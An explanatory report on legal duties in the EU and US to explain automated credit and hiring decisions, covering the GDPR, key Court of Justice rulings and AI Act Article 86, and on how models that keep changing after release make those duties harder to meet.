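# Legal duties to explain AI decisions in the EU and the US, and their limits for systems that keep changing

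## Explanations, decisions and systems that change after release

Several laws in the European Union and the United States require companies and public bodies to explain certain decisions they make with artificial intelligence, such as refusing credit or rejecting a job application. EU law ties most of these duties to how the decision was made and how seriously it affects the person it concerns (the "affected person"). The United States has no general right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and relies on narrower rules for fields such as credit. The EU's AI Act calls the organisation that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it its deployer, so a bank that uses a credit model it built itself is both. All these duties are harder to meet when the system behind a decision has changed by the time someone asks for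 an explanation.

An algorithm at Deutsche Kreditbank, a German bank, rejected a customer's credit card application without giving reasons. He had a good credit history and a high income, according to the fines database Enforcement Tracker, so he asked why. The bank gave him general information about the scoring procedure but nothing about his own case, according to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*. The Berlin data protection authority fined the bank 300,000 euros in May 2023. "Those affected must be able to understand the automated decision," the commissioner, Meike Kamp, said in a statement that IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes. Hamburg's authority fined another company 492,000 euros and made the fine public on 30 September 2025, as Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025)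 reports. That company had also refused card applications with no human involved, and datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* calls its answers to applicants boilerplate.

### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

Take a very small credit model, version 1, which computes

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) + years at current address − 3 × missed payments

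The lender approves anyone who scores at least 10 points. An applicant gets 6 points for earning 30,000 euros and 4 for having lived at her address for four years, and loses 3 for one missed payment. Her score is 7, so the lender refuses her.

A general explanation of this model would give the formula or say in words that income and a settled address raise the score and missed payments lower it. It applies to every applicant, and the lender could have written it before she applied. An explanation of the decision about her has to start from her own figures. She fell three points short, and the missed payment lowered her score by exactly three. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, uses the common technical names for the two kinds of explanation. A global explanation covers the overall operation of the model, its training and its approved uses, while a local explanation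 covers the features that influenced one outcome. Because this formula is so short, an applicant who has it can work out the local explanation by hand, but the version in words doesn't let her tell whether her income or her payment record led to the refusal.

The local explanation the applicant needs depends on how she plans to use it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives three aims for an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to change one's behaviour to get a better result next time. To contest the refusal, she needs to know that the lender counted one missed payment, which she can check against her own records. If the entry is wrong, her correct score is 10 and she passes. To do better next time, she needs a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision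 to go the other way. Several are true in her case, since a clean payment record, an income of 45,000 euros or seven years at the same address would each have brought her score to 10. But she cannot undo a missed payment, and she would have to wait three more years to reach seven at her address.

The lender's risk manager wants to know whether the model still separates people who repay from people who default. A regulator may want to know whether the points for years at an address disadvantage young people or recent arrivals, and no single applicant's explanation could answer that. Loredan says more generally that engineers, company officers, regulators and users each need a different amount of detail.

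Banks do not always distinguish between these audiences. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops on AI with 13 banks in the summer of 2025. The ECB's slides, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), report that most of the banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but that the banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice. Much of what they described was monitoring through dashboards, expert review of parameters, and measures of how much each input contributes. A bank could therefore call its model explainable in good faith, meaning that its staff can supervise it, and still have nothing useful to send to a refused applicant.

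### Opaque and interpretable models

Version 1 is an interpretable model, meaning that its own calculation can be read as the explanation. Logistic regression, long used in credit scoring, takes the same kind of weighted sum and converts it into a probability. The ECB cited the transparency of such models in a 2026 opinion (summarised by the consultancy iason) proposing that the AI Act should generally not treat them as high-risk. A single decision tree is also readable, as a chain of yes-or-no questions, but other models are opaque. Widely used methods such as XGBoost add up the results of so many trees that nobody can follow the sum by eye. Neural networks, which pass the data through layers of learned, non-linear calculations, are even harder to follow, because the features they form along the way need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. For opaque models, lenders use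 a separate method to estimate, after the output, how much each input mattered. The results are computed reasons (called "post-hoc explanations" in the research literature), and they may not match what the model did.

### How systems change

An update is any change to a system after release that can alter its outputs, whoever or whatever makes it. Some updates involve no new data. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical human resources department that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings of its recruitment tool. Whoever chose those numbers can explain the choice. Other kinds of update give people progressively less control over what changes.

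Scheduled retraining keeps the decision with the deployer, or with a provider working to an agreed timetable. Lenders retrain because borrowers' behaviour changes and a fixed model's predictions get worse. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, measured this decline on three sets of past loans, treating the later loans as if the model were in live use. A standard measure of how well the model tells defaulters from good payers fell by 4, 7 and 16 percent. They propose that every month or quarter the lender train new models on the newest data, either adding it to the old data or dropping the oldest part, and test them and the current model on the same recent loans. The lender then uses the best one, with people overseeing the choice. In all three trials the original model was replaced after the first round, and on the vehicle loans a different type of algorithm was eventually chosen. Each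 new version also gave the variables different weights. If the lender in the example retrained version 1 into a version 2 in this way, the same applicant might no longer score 7.

Some lenders update their credit models much more often than others. Amed and colleagues write that these models usually stay unchanged for nearly a year. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study based on nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi, found a large bank that updated its behavioural loan models once a month. A start-up there updated its models less regularly because it trusted its assumptions about borrowers' psychology more than constant updates.

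When a vendor replaces the model underneath a product, the deployer may have no say. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its cloud service and automatically moved customers on standard deployments to GPT-5.1. In *Model retirements*, Microsoft promises at least 60 days' notice and about 90 days to test the replacement. Customers can turn off the automatic upgrade, but their deployment then stops working on the retirement date, and Microsoft grants no extensions. Customers elsewhere can get less warning. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) describes software that calls a model by a general name such as "gpt-4o" instead of a dated version. The provider can point that name at a newer model, so the software can behave differently even if the deployer has changed nothing.

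Such a swap can matter a great deal when the model grades people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models' essay scores before and after five version changes and found that the severity of the marking shifted in all five. The direction of the shift varied even within one family of models, so a deployer could not have corrected for it in advance. A new version can also get individual cases wrong that the old one got right, even if it does better overall. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites earlier work by Echterhoff and colleagues on these "negative flips".

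Unlike the systems discussed so far, a self-evolving system changes its own weights, memory, prompts, tools or code while in use, without a person approving each change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses a similar definition. In this literature, an agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps. The survey classes an agent as self-evolving according to which of its internal states it can modify on its own, regardless of which parts it contains. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds the sensible requirement that stored records must shape later behaviour, so a log that the system never reads back does not count. The monthly contest between credit models would count if the winner went into service without anyone's approval.

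The simplest self-evolving system is a model that adjusts its weights after each new case. This is attractive in fraud detection. *When to Retrain* (2026) opens with a fraud model whose error rate climbs five percent in an afternoon, and the team must decide whether to retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence or wait for next week's scheduled refresh. If the model learned from every confirmed fraud, the team would no longer make that decision, and two payments an hour apart would be assessed by slightly different models. The method suits credit less well. A common definition of default, Amed and colleagues note, is a payment 90 days overdue within twelve months of the loan, so the lender waits up to a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have.

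An agent can also change by accumulating memory, even if its model stays the same. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant finds and flags candidates for recruiters. Josh Bersin's *LinkedIn Enters AI Agent Race With LinkedIn Hiring Assistant* (2024) describes its "Experiential Memory", which stores a recruiter's searches and activity and tunes later results to them. LinkedIn has since built a shared memory system for such products, the Cognitive Memory Agent, which InfoQ's *Designing Memory for AI Agents* (2026) presents as a solution to language models starting every session from nothing. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) tests whether a hiring assistant can infer, over two weeks of a recruiter's projects, which stated requirements are strict and which are flexible. Suppose an advertisement asks for five years' experience and the assistant has inferred that this recruiter will accept four. A candidate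 with four years could then rank higher in June than in March, or higher with one recruiter than with another, and nothing in the advertisement or the model's weights would show why.

Human control is weakest where an agent rewrites its own instructions or code. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives the examples of GEPA, which revises an agent's standing prompt using feedback, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits the agent's code. Both come from research, not from lending or hiring.

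### Which changes affect decisions about people today

Evidence from European lending suggests that banks retrain their models under human control. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, because they wanted their models to stay stable and auditable. Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, mostly with models based on decision trees that they had built themselves, and none used generative AI for it. People still made most of the decisions. The exception was small retail loans, which the ECB's slides describe as "sometimes" automated on one page and "often" on another. The sample is small and the banks were describing their own practice, so Singh and colleagues' warning against generalising to the whole sector applies.

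Those workshops are also more than a year old, and language models have since taken on work closer to the loan decision. MTR Legal's Berlin customer dealt only with a scoring algorithm, but a business borrower in 2026 may also have a machine-drafted file. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft the memos that loan officers read, often without updating their own rules. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes the first AI agent at TD, a Canadian-American bank, which gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. This work prepares for a decision, though a memo can influence the officer who reads it. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises some skepticism about banks' larger claims about AI adoption.

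Hiring depends much more on vendors. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses at the firms it surveyed. In human resources the share was 65 percent, the highest of any business function, according to Tech Monitor. The survey covers only financial firms in one country. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* reported that a follow-up survey was under way, with results due by the end of 2026. Even so, a rejected job applicant is more likely than a refused borrower to face a system that has changed since the rejection because a vendor has replaced its model or its memory has grown. For the borrower, the more likely change is that the bank has retrained the model itself.

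## What EU data protection law requires companies to explain

The authorities in Berlin and Hamburg imposed their fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR has no article titled "right to an explanation". Lawyers have had to derive the right from four articles and a passage in the preamble, and some argued that this could not be done. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

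### Four articles and a recital

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let her ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

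Articles 13 to 15 set out the duties to inform. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets them from somewhere else, such as a credit agency. In both cases the controller must tell her, without waiting for a request, that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her what the processing could mean for her. Article 15, in the same words, entitles her to this information on request, along with a copy of her data. A lender must give an applicant the Article 13 information when it collects her data, before it has decided anything, but she can make an Article 15 request after a refusal. The lender then normally has a month to answer.

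Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision itself. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own. Recital 71 gives two examples of decisions that Article 22 covers: recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The safeguards it lists include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

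### The dispute over whether the right existed

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that lawmakers had considered a binding right but left it in a recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is a decision, so they can only require general information about how a system works. Wachter and her colleagues argued that Article 15 does not require more, because it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14.

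Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable her to use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be neatly separated from explaining a decision, because someone who has her own data and fully understands the model can work out her own result. This is true of the small credit model in the previous section, but only if she has the version that was used to decide her case. An applicant refused under version 1 cannot work out the reason from version 2's formula.

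### When a decision is solely automated

A controller must explain the logic of decisions "at least" when they fall under Article 22. If a person takes part in the decision, the controller can argue that it is not solely automated and that the duty does not apply. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token gesture by a human is not enough to support this argument. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body under the GDPR, later endorsed the guidelines.

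In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found, on the evidence before it, that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

Credit agencies raised a different difficulty, because the agency calculates the score but the lender refuses the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave one refused applicant her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It could also argue that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *SCHUFA Holding*, case C-634/21, in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending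 a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency would owe her no explanation and the bank could not give one without knowing how the score was calculated.

In SCHUFA, the referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That made it an easy case, and the judgment gives little guidance on loan officers who read a machine's score or memo and occasionally overrule it. Such cases are probably common, since people still made most of the lending decisions at the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers those decisions only if the officers draw strongly on a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not require the decision to be solely automated.

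### The 10-euro phone contract

A woman the Court calls CK wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough for payments of 10 euros a month. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

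It had told her very little. It had sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. That ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then turned to Vienna's administrative court, which had to determine what exactly the agency must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

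- the personal data the agency had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (an agency might, for instance, treat everyone between 30 and 39 alike).

So that CK could check the answer, the expert also wanted the agency to add a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule.

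The information the agency had sent CK, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was incorrect. It reasoned that if the law gave her no way to verify the information, any controller could send out false information and the right would be worthless. It sent a long series of questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, which answered on 27 February 2025.

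### What the Court required

The Court began with the wording of Article 15, which varies between languages. The Dutch version refers to "useful" information and the Polish to "important" information, and the Court decided that all these meanings apply together. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court included both in its own definition. It then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that a person cannot properly give her point of view on a decision or contest it if she does not understand the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore entitles her to the information she needs to use her rights under Article 22.

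The Court concluded from this, in paragraph 57, that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The Court cited recital 71 in support, but based the right on Article 15 itself, which is binding. The ruling settles the main point of the academic dispute in favour of those who believed the right existed, on grounds close to those of Selbst and Powles.

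Paragraph 58 defines the right as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The controller must give the explanation in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Under paragraph 59, it cannot just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court also quoted the 2018 guidelines, which call for simple ways of telling people the rationale or criteria for a decision and do not necessarily require the full algorithm. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A controller cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining.

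The Court's most practical suggestion is in paragraph 62. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender in the earlier example could tell its applicant that she would have reached the pass mark if she had not missed the payment, and it would not have to reveal its formula. The Court said only that a national court "could" find this sufficient, so a controller may meet the duty in other ways.

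The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it only partly addressed the concern about false information. Under the general right of access in Article 15, CK can check her personal data and obtain the credit profile that the phone operator actually received. The agency must also explain how it arrived at that profile, including why the result differed from the one it had disclosed to her. But she cannot tell from a counterfactual explanation alone whether it is true. If she suspects that it is false, she will usually need an authority or a court to examine the model.

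### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA had both relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law also supported Dun & Bradstreet, because it generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would expose the business secrets of the controller or someone else. A scoring formula can easily qualify as a trade secret under EU law, which requires that the information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

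The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like Austria's. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the affected person may see. That may be only part of the information, but under recital 63 secrecy should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

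This takes the first decision about secrecy away from the company, which seems right, since a company that judges its own claim has an incentive to uphold it. It also creates a problem for deployers, such as an employer that rents a recruitment tool and has never seen the vendor's formula. Unless its contract requires the vendor to supply the information, the employer may be unable to give it to a court, and may be in breach over a model it neither built nor controls.

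### What "actually applied" means for a changed system

An explanation of what the controller "actually applied" has to cover the version of the system that produced the decision, which is hard to do if the system has since changed. The Court was not deciding a case about a changing model, however. It did not find that Dun & Bradstreet had updated its formula between scoring CK and answering her, and it left open why the two results differed.

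Suppose the lender in the earlier example has replaced version 1 with a version 2, which computes

score = 3 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) + ½ × years at current address − missed payments

and keeps the pass mark of 10. Version 1 gave the refused applicant 7 points. For the same income of 30,000 euros, four years at her address and one missed payment, version 2 gives her 9 + 2 − 1 = 10, which is a pass. If the lender answers her request by running her old data through its current model, it will send her a favourable score to explain a refusal, much as Dun & Bradstreet did with CK. Nor can the lender use version 2 to tell her what would have had to be different, because under version 2 she has already passed. By the Court's reasoning in paragraph 65, it would have to explain how version 1 arrived at 7.

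The expert's test is even harder to pass. Scores from the six months before and after are a useful check only if the same rule produced them all, so the model must either have stayed the same for that year or still be available to run on later applicants. Credit models that stay unchanged for nearly a year, as Amed and colleagues describe, would come close to passing. The Nairobi bank that updated its behavioural loan models every month would have about one month of comparable scores. A fraud model that learns from each confirmed case might have no two scores from exactly the same rule. Failing the test does not in itself breach the GDPR, because the Court did not make the list compulsory. But the Vienna court believed that nobody could verify the agency's answer with anything less, and CK could not make the comparison if the system were self-evolving.

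The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse suggests that it would also reject a controller's claim that its system has changed too often for the controller to know how the system made an earlier decision. The two situations differ somewhat, because a controller can simplify a complicated calculation for an applicant but cannot describe one it kept no record of.

Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR contain no explicit duty to store old versions of a model. The best argument for an implied duty is Article 5(2), which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A controller can hardly demonstrate that an explanation describes what it actually applied without a snapshot, meaning a stored copy of everything that determined the system's output when it made the decision. But the GDPR also prohibits controllers from keeping personal data for longer than they need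 it, and a snapshot of an agent's memory may contain a lot of data about other people.

The Court considered a similar conflict in 2009 in *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07), under the GDPR's predecessor. A resident of Rotterdam had asked who had received his data over the past two years, but the city could tell him only about the most recent year because it automatically deleted older records. The Court held that the right of access necessarily covers the past. Deleting those records after a year, while keeping the underlying data much longer, did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. A copy of a model is much larger than a record of who received someone's data, so a controller with a large system would have a stronger argument that storing copies is an excessive burden. Even so, *Rijkeboer* makes it risky for a controller to delete the evidence and assume that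 it then has nothing to disclose.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus (2025/0360), a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, reproduces the Commission's wording in its February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The article would have replaced a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the exceptions applied. The existing exceptions would have remained, but a controller could have relied on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision instead.

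That addition would help lenders most. At present, a lender that says it needs automation for its contracts is likely to face the objection that a loan officer could make the decision. The change from a right to a permission was partly one of tone, but it would also have made the Court's reading of Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding* harder to defend. The Court had read the article as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

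Early in 2026, the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the Article 22 amendments, which EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The amendments came back in a milder form in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the presidency to the member states, preserves the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It moves the concession to business to a recital, under which automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if it is not the only way to take the decision. In the next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, Article 22 again opens with the person's right not to be subject to such decisions. It also keeps the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision.

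Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the May draft suggests the Council's wording but does not confirm it. Parliament had still not adopted a position in late October, and talks cannot begin until it does. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments there. In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council and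 Parliament may therefore end up close to the present Article 22.

Other parts of the package could matter more to someone seeking an explanation. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse an Article 15 request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A lender might have tried to use this rule against an applicant who mainly wanted her loan. The Council of the EU's May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. It also treats a request as abusive if it is intended to adversely affect a court case, and a lender in a lawsuit with a refused applicant might invoke this provision. The draft exempts some small, low-risk businesses from the duty to inform people under Article 13, unless they make automated decisions under Article 22. It does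 not change the text of Article 15, including the words on which the Court based the right to an explanation.

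## What the EU AI Act requires companies to explain, and from when

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers a decision only if it is solely automated, so a loan officer who takes a real part in a decision can put it outside that right. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) also points out this limit. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human made the final choice. Lawmakers added the article late in the drafting, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) notes that many papers on explainability overlook it. The right probably does not apply until 2 December 2027, though there is an argument that it has applied since August 2026.

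### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The relevant part for loans and jobs is Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as employment, education, policing and essential services. A system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of these uses.

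According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, point 4 of the annex covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which finds and flags candidates, appears to fit. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, which includes private borrowers but not limited companies. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, for which learning from every new case is most useful.

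The high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. The definition covers self-evolving systems, since it says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It excludes systems that only apply rules written entirely by people, so if the lender's staff had chosen the weights in version 1 themselves, the model would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, though the GDPR would still apply.

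Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so providers have some room to avoid the high-risk rules through how they describe that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder. A vendor that markets a general assistant for every kind of business task could not avoid the rules by banning recruitment in its terms of service while its sales examples encouraged it. If the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment and an employer uses the assistant to rank CVs anyway, the employer may take on the provider's obligations. The guidelines will not be binding, even once final. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum expects the final version by August 2027.

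Article 6(3) contains a more important exemption. A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment that someone else makes. TD's mortgage agent, which gathers missing documents and verifies data, might qualify if a European bank used it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which excludes most scoring tools. The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt and must document its assessment, but only authorities can demand to see the document. In July 2026 lawmakers also dropped the requirement to put a short summary of the grounds for the exemption in the EU's database. An affected person could therefore lose her right to an explanation because of an assessment she cannot read.

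### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and maintenance, including software updates. They must list any pre-determined changes, meaning those the provider described and had assessed in advance. They must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output.

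Because of the words "where applicable", a provider must describe its system's explanation function if there is one, but the list does not require the system to have one. The general duty of transparent design may require one in some cases, because a recruiter can hardly interpret a score of 62 out of 100 without knowing what raised or lowered it. But Article 13 ties the necessary degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is not in that section. A vendor could therefore argue that it must make its scores usable by recruiters but does not have to equip an employer to explain a rejection to a candidate. An employer would benefit from settling this in the contract.

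*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving each explanation a card that presents it in accessible terms and states its limitations. The paper suggests that these cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and deployers answer requests under Article 86. Knowing the limitations would help both a recruiter deciding whether to trust a ranking and a candidate who wants to challenge it, but the two will probably need different cards.

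### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against trusting it too readily, and disregard or override it. The provider builds in the tools for this or tells the deployer what to set up. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

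These requirements resemble the test for genuine human involvement in the 2018 GDPR guidelines. Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision, but a deployer that has a competent person review each one can more easily argue that its decisions are not solely automated and that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of them. Better oversight under the AI Act could therefore weaken an applicant's position under the GDPR, though Article 86 would make up for at least part of the loss.

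### Notice to the affected person

People are unlikely to ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision if they do not know the system was used. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the system's use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* sets no deadline for this notice and requires no details. Recital 93 adds that the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. However, an employer could comply with the article itself by adding one sentence to its application form.

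Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform employees and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Anyone subject to a decision may ask the deployer to explain it, so a rejected job applicant can go to the employer without finding out who built its recruitment tool. Article 86 covers only a decision "taken by the deployer", which may exclude some credit decisions. If an agency runs the scoring system and a bank merely receives the score, the agency is arguably the deployer, but the bank takes the decision. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in *SCHUFA Holding* by treating the score itself as a decision. It is unsettled whether the Court would read the AI Act the same way.

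The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. As in the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person's own view counts, so they should not have to prove the harm before getting an explanation.

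Recital 171 describes the right more narrowly, as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. An employer might rely on that word if its recruiter read every application and used the tool's ranking only to decide which to read first. But the word does not appear in Article 86, and a recital cannot override an article. If the ranking made a real difference to the outcome, the employer would probably have to explain it.

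The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. Suppose a recruitment tool ranked a candidate 212th out of 300 and the recruiter read only the first 50 applications. To explain the tool's role, the employer would have to say that the ranking determined whose application a person read. The main elements might be that the advertisement asked for five years' experience and she had four. If the recruiter had read her application and rejected her because of a typing error, that would also be a main element, even though the tool had nothing to do with it. Article 86 is therefore wider than the GDPR right, which covers only the automated part. It is narrower in that it does not mention the system's logic, so the employer could perhaps say less about how the tool calculates its ranking.

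Article 86 refers to the decision "taken", so the explanation has to describe the system as it was at the time. If the tool has since inferred that this recruiter accepts four years' experience, running the candidate's application again might put her in the first 50, but the new ranking would not explain why she was rejected. The article sets no time limit for requests, but deployers may delete a system's logs after six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires longer storage.

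Article 86(2) removes the right to an explanation where EU or national law provides for exceptions or restrictions, as long as these comply with EU law, but it does not list permissible grounds. The Court of Justice rejected Austria's blanket exclusion for trade secrets under the GDPR, so it would be risky for a member state to write a similar one for the AI Act.

### How Article 86 fits with other EU laws

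Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirmed that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so they will mostly have to rely on the GDPR for those decisions.

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also lets a borrower request a clear and comprehensible explanation of her creditworthiness assessment if it involved automated processing of personal data. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, which is probably right for ordinary consumer loans but too broad in general. For example, the directive does not cover mortgages, so a mortgage applicant may still need Article 86 if a loan officer used a score to help decide her case.

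| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The controller | The lender | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Similarly serious decisions based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system |
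| What the explanation covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

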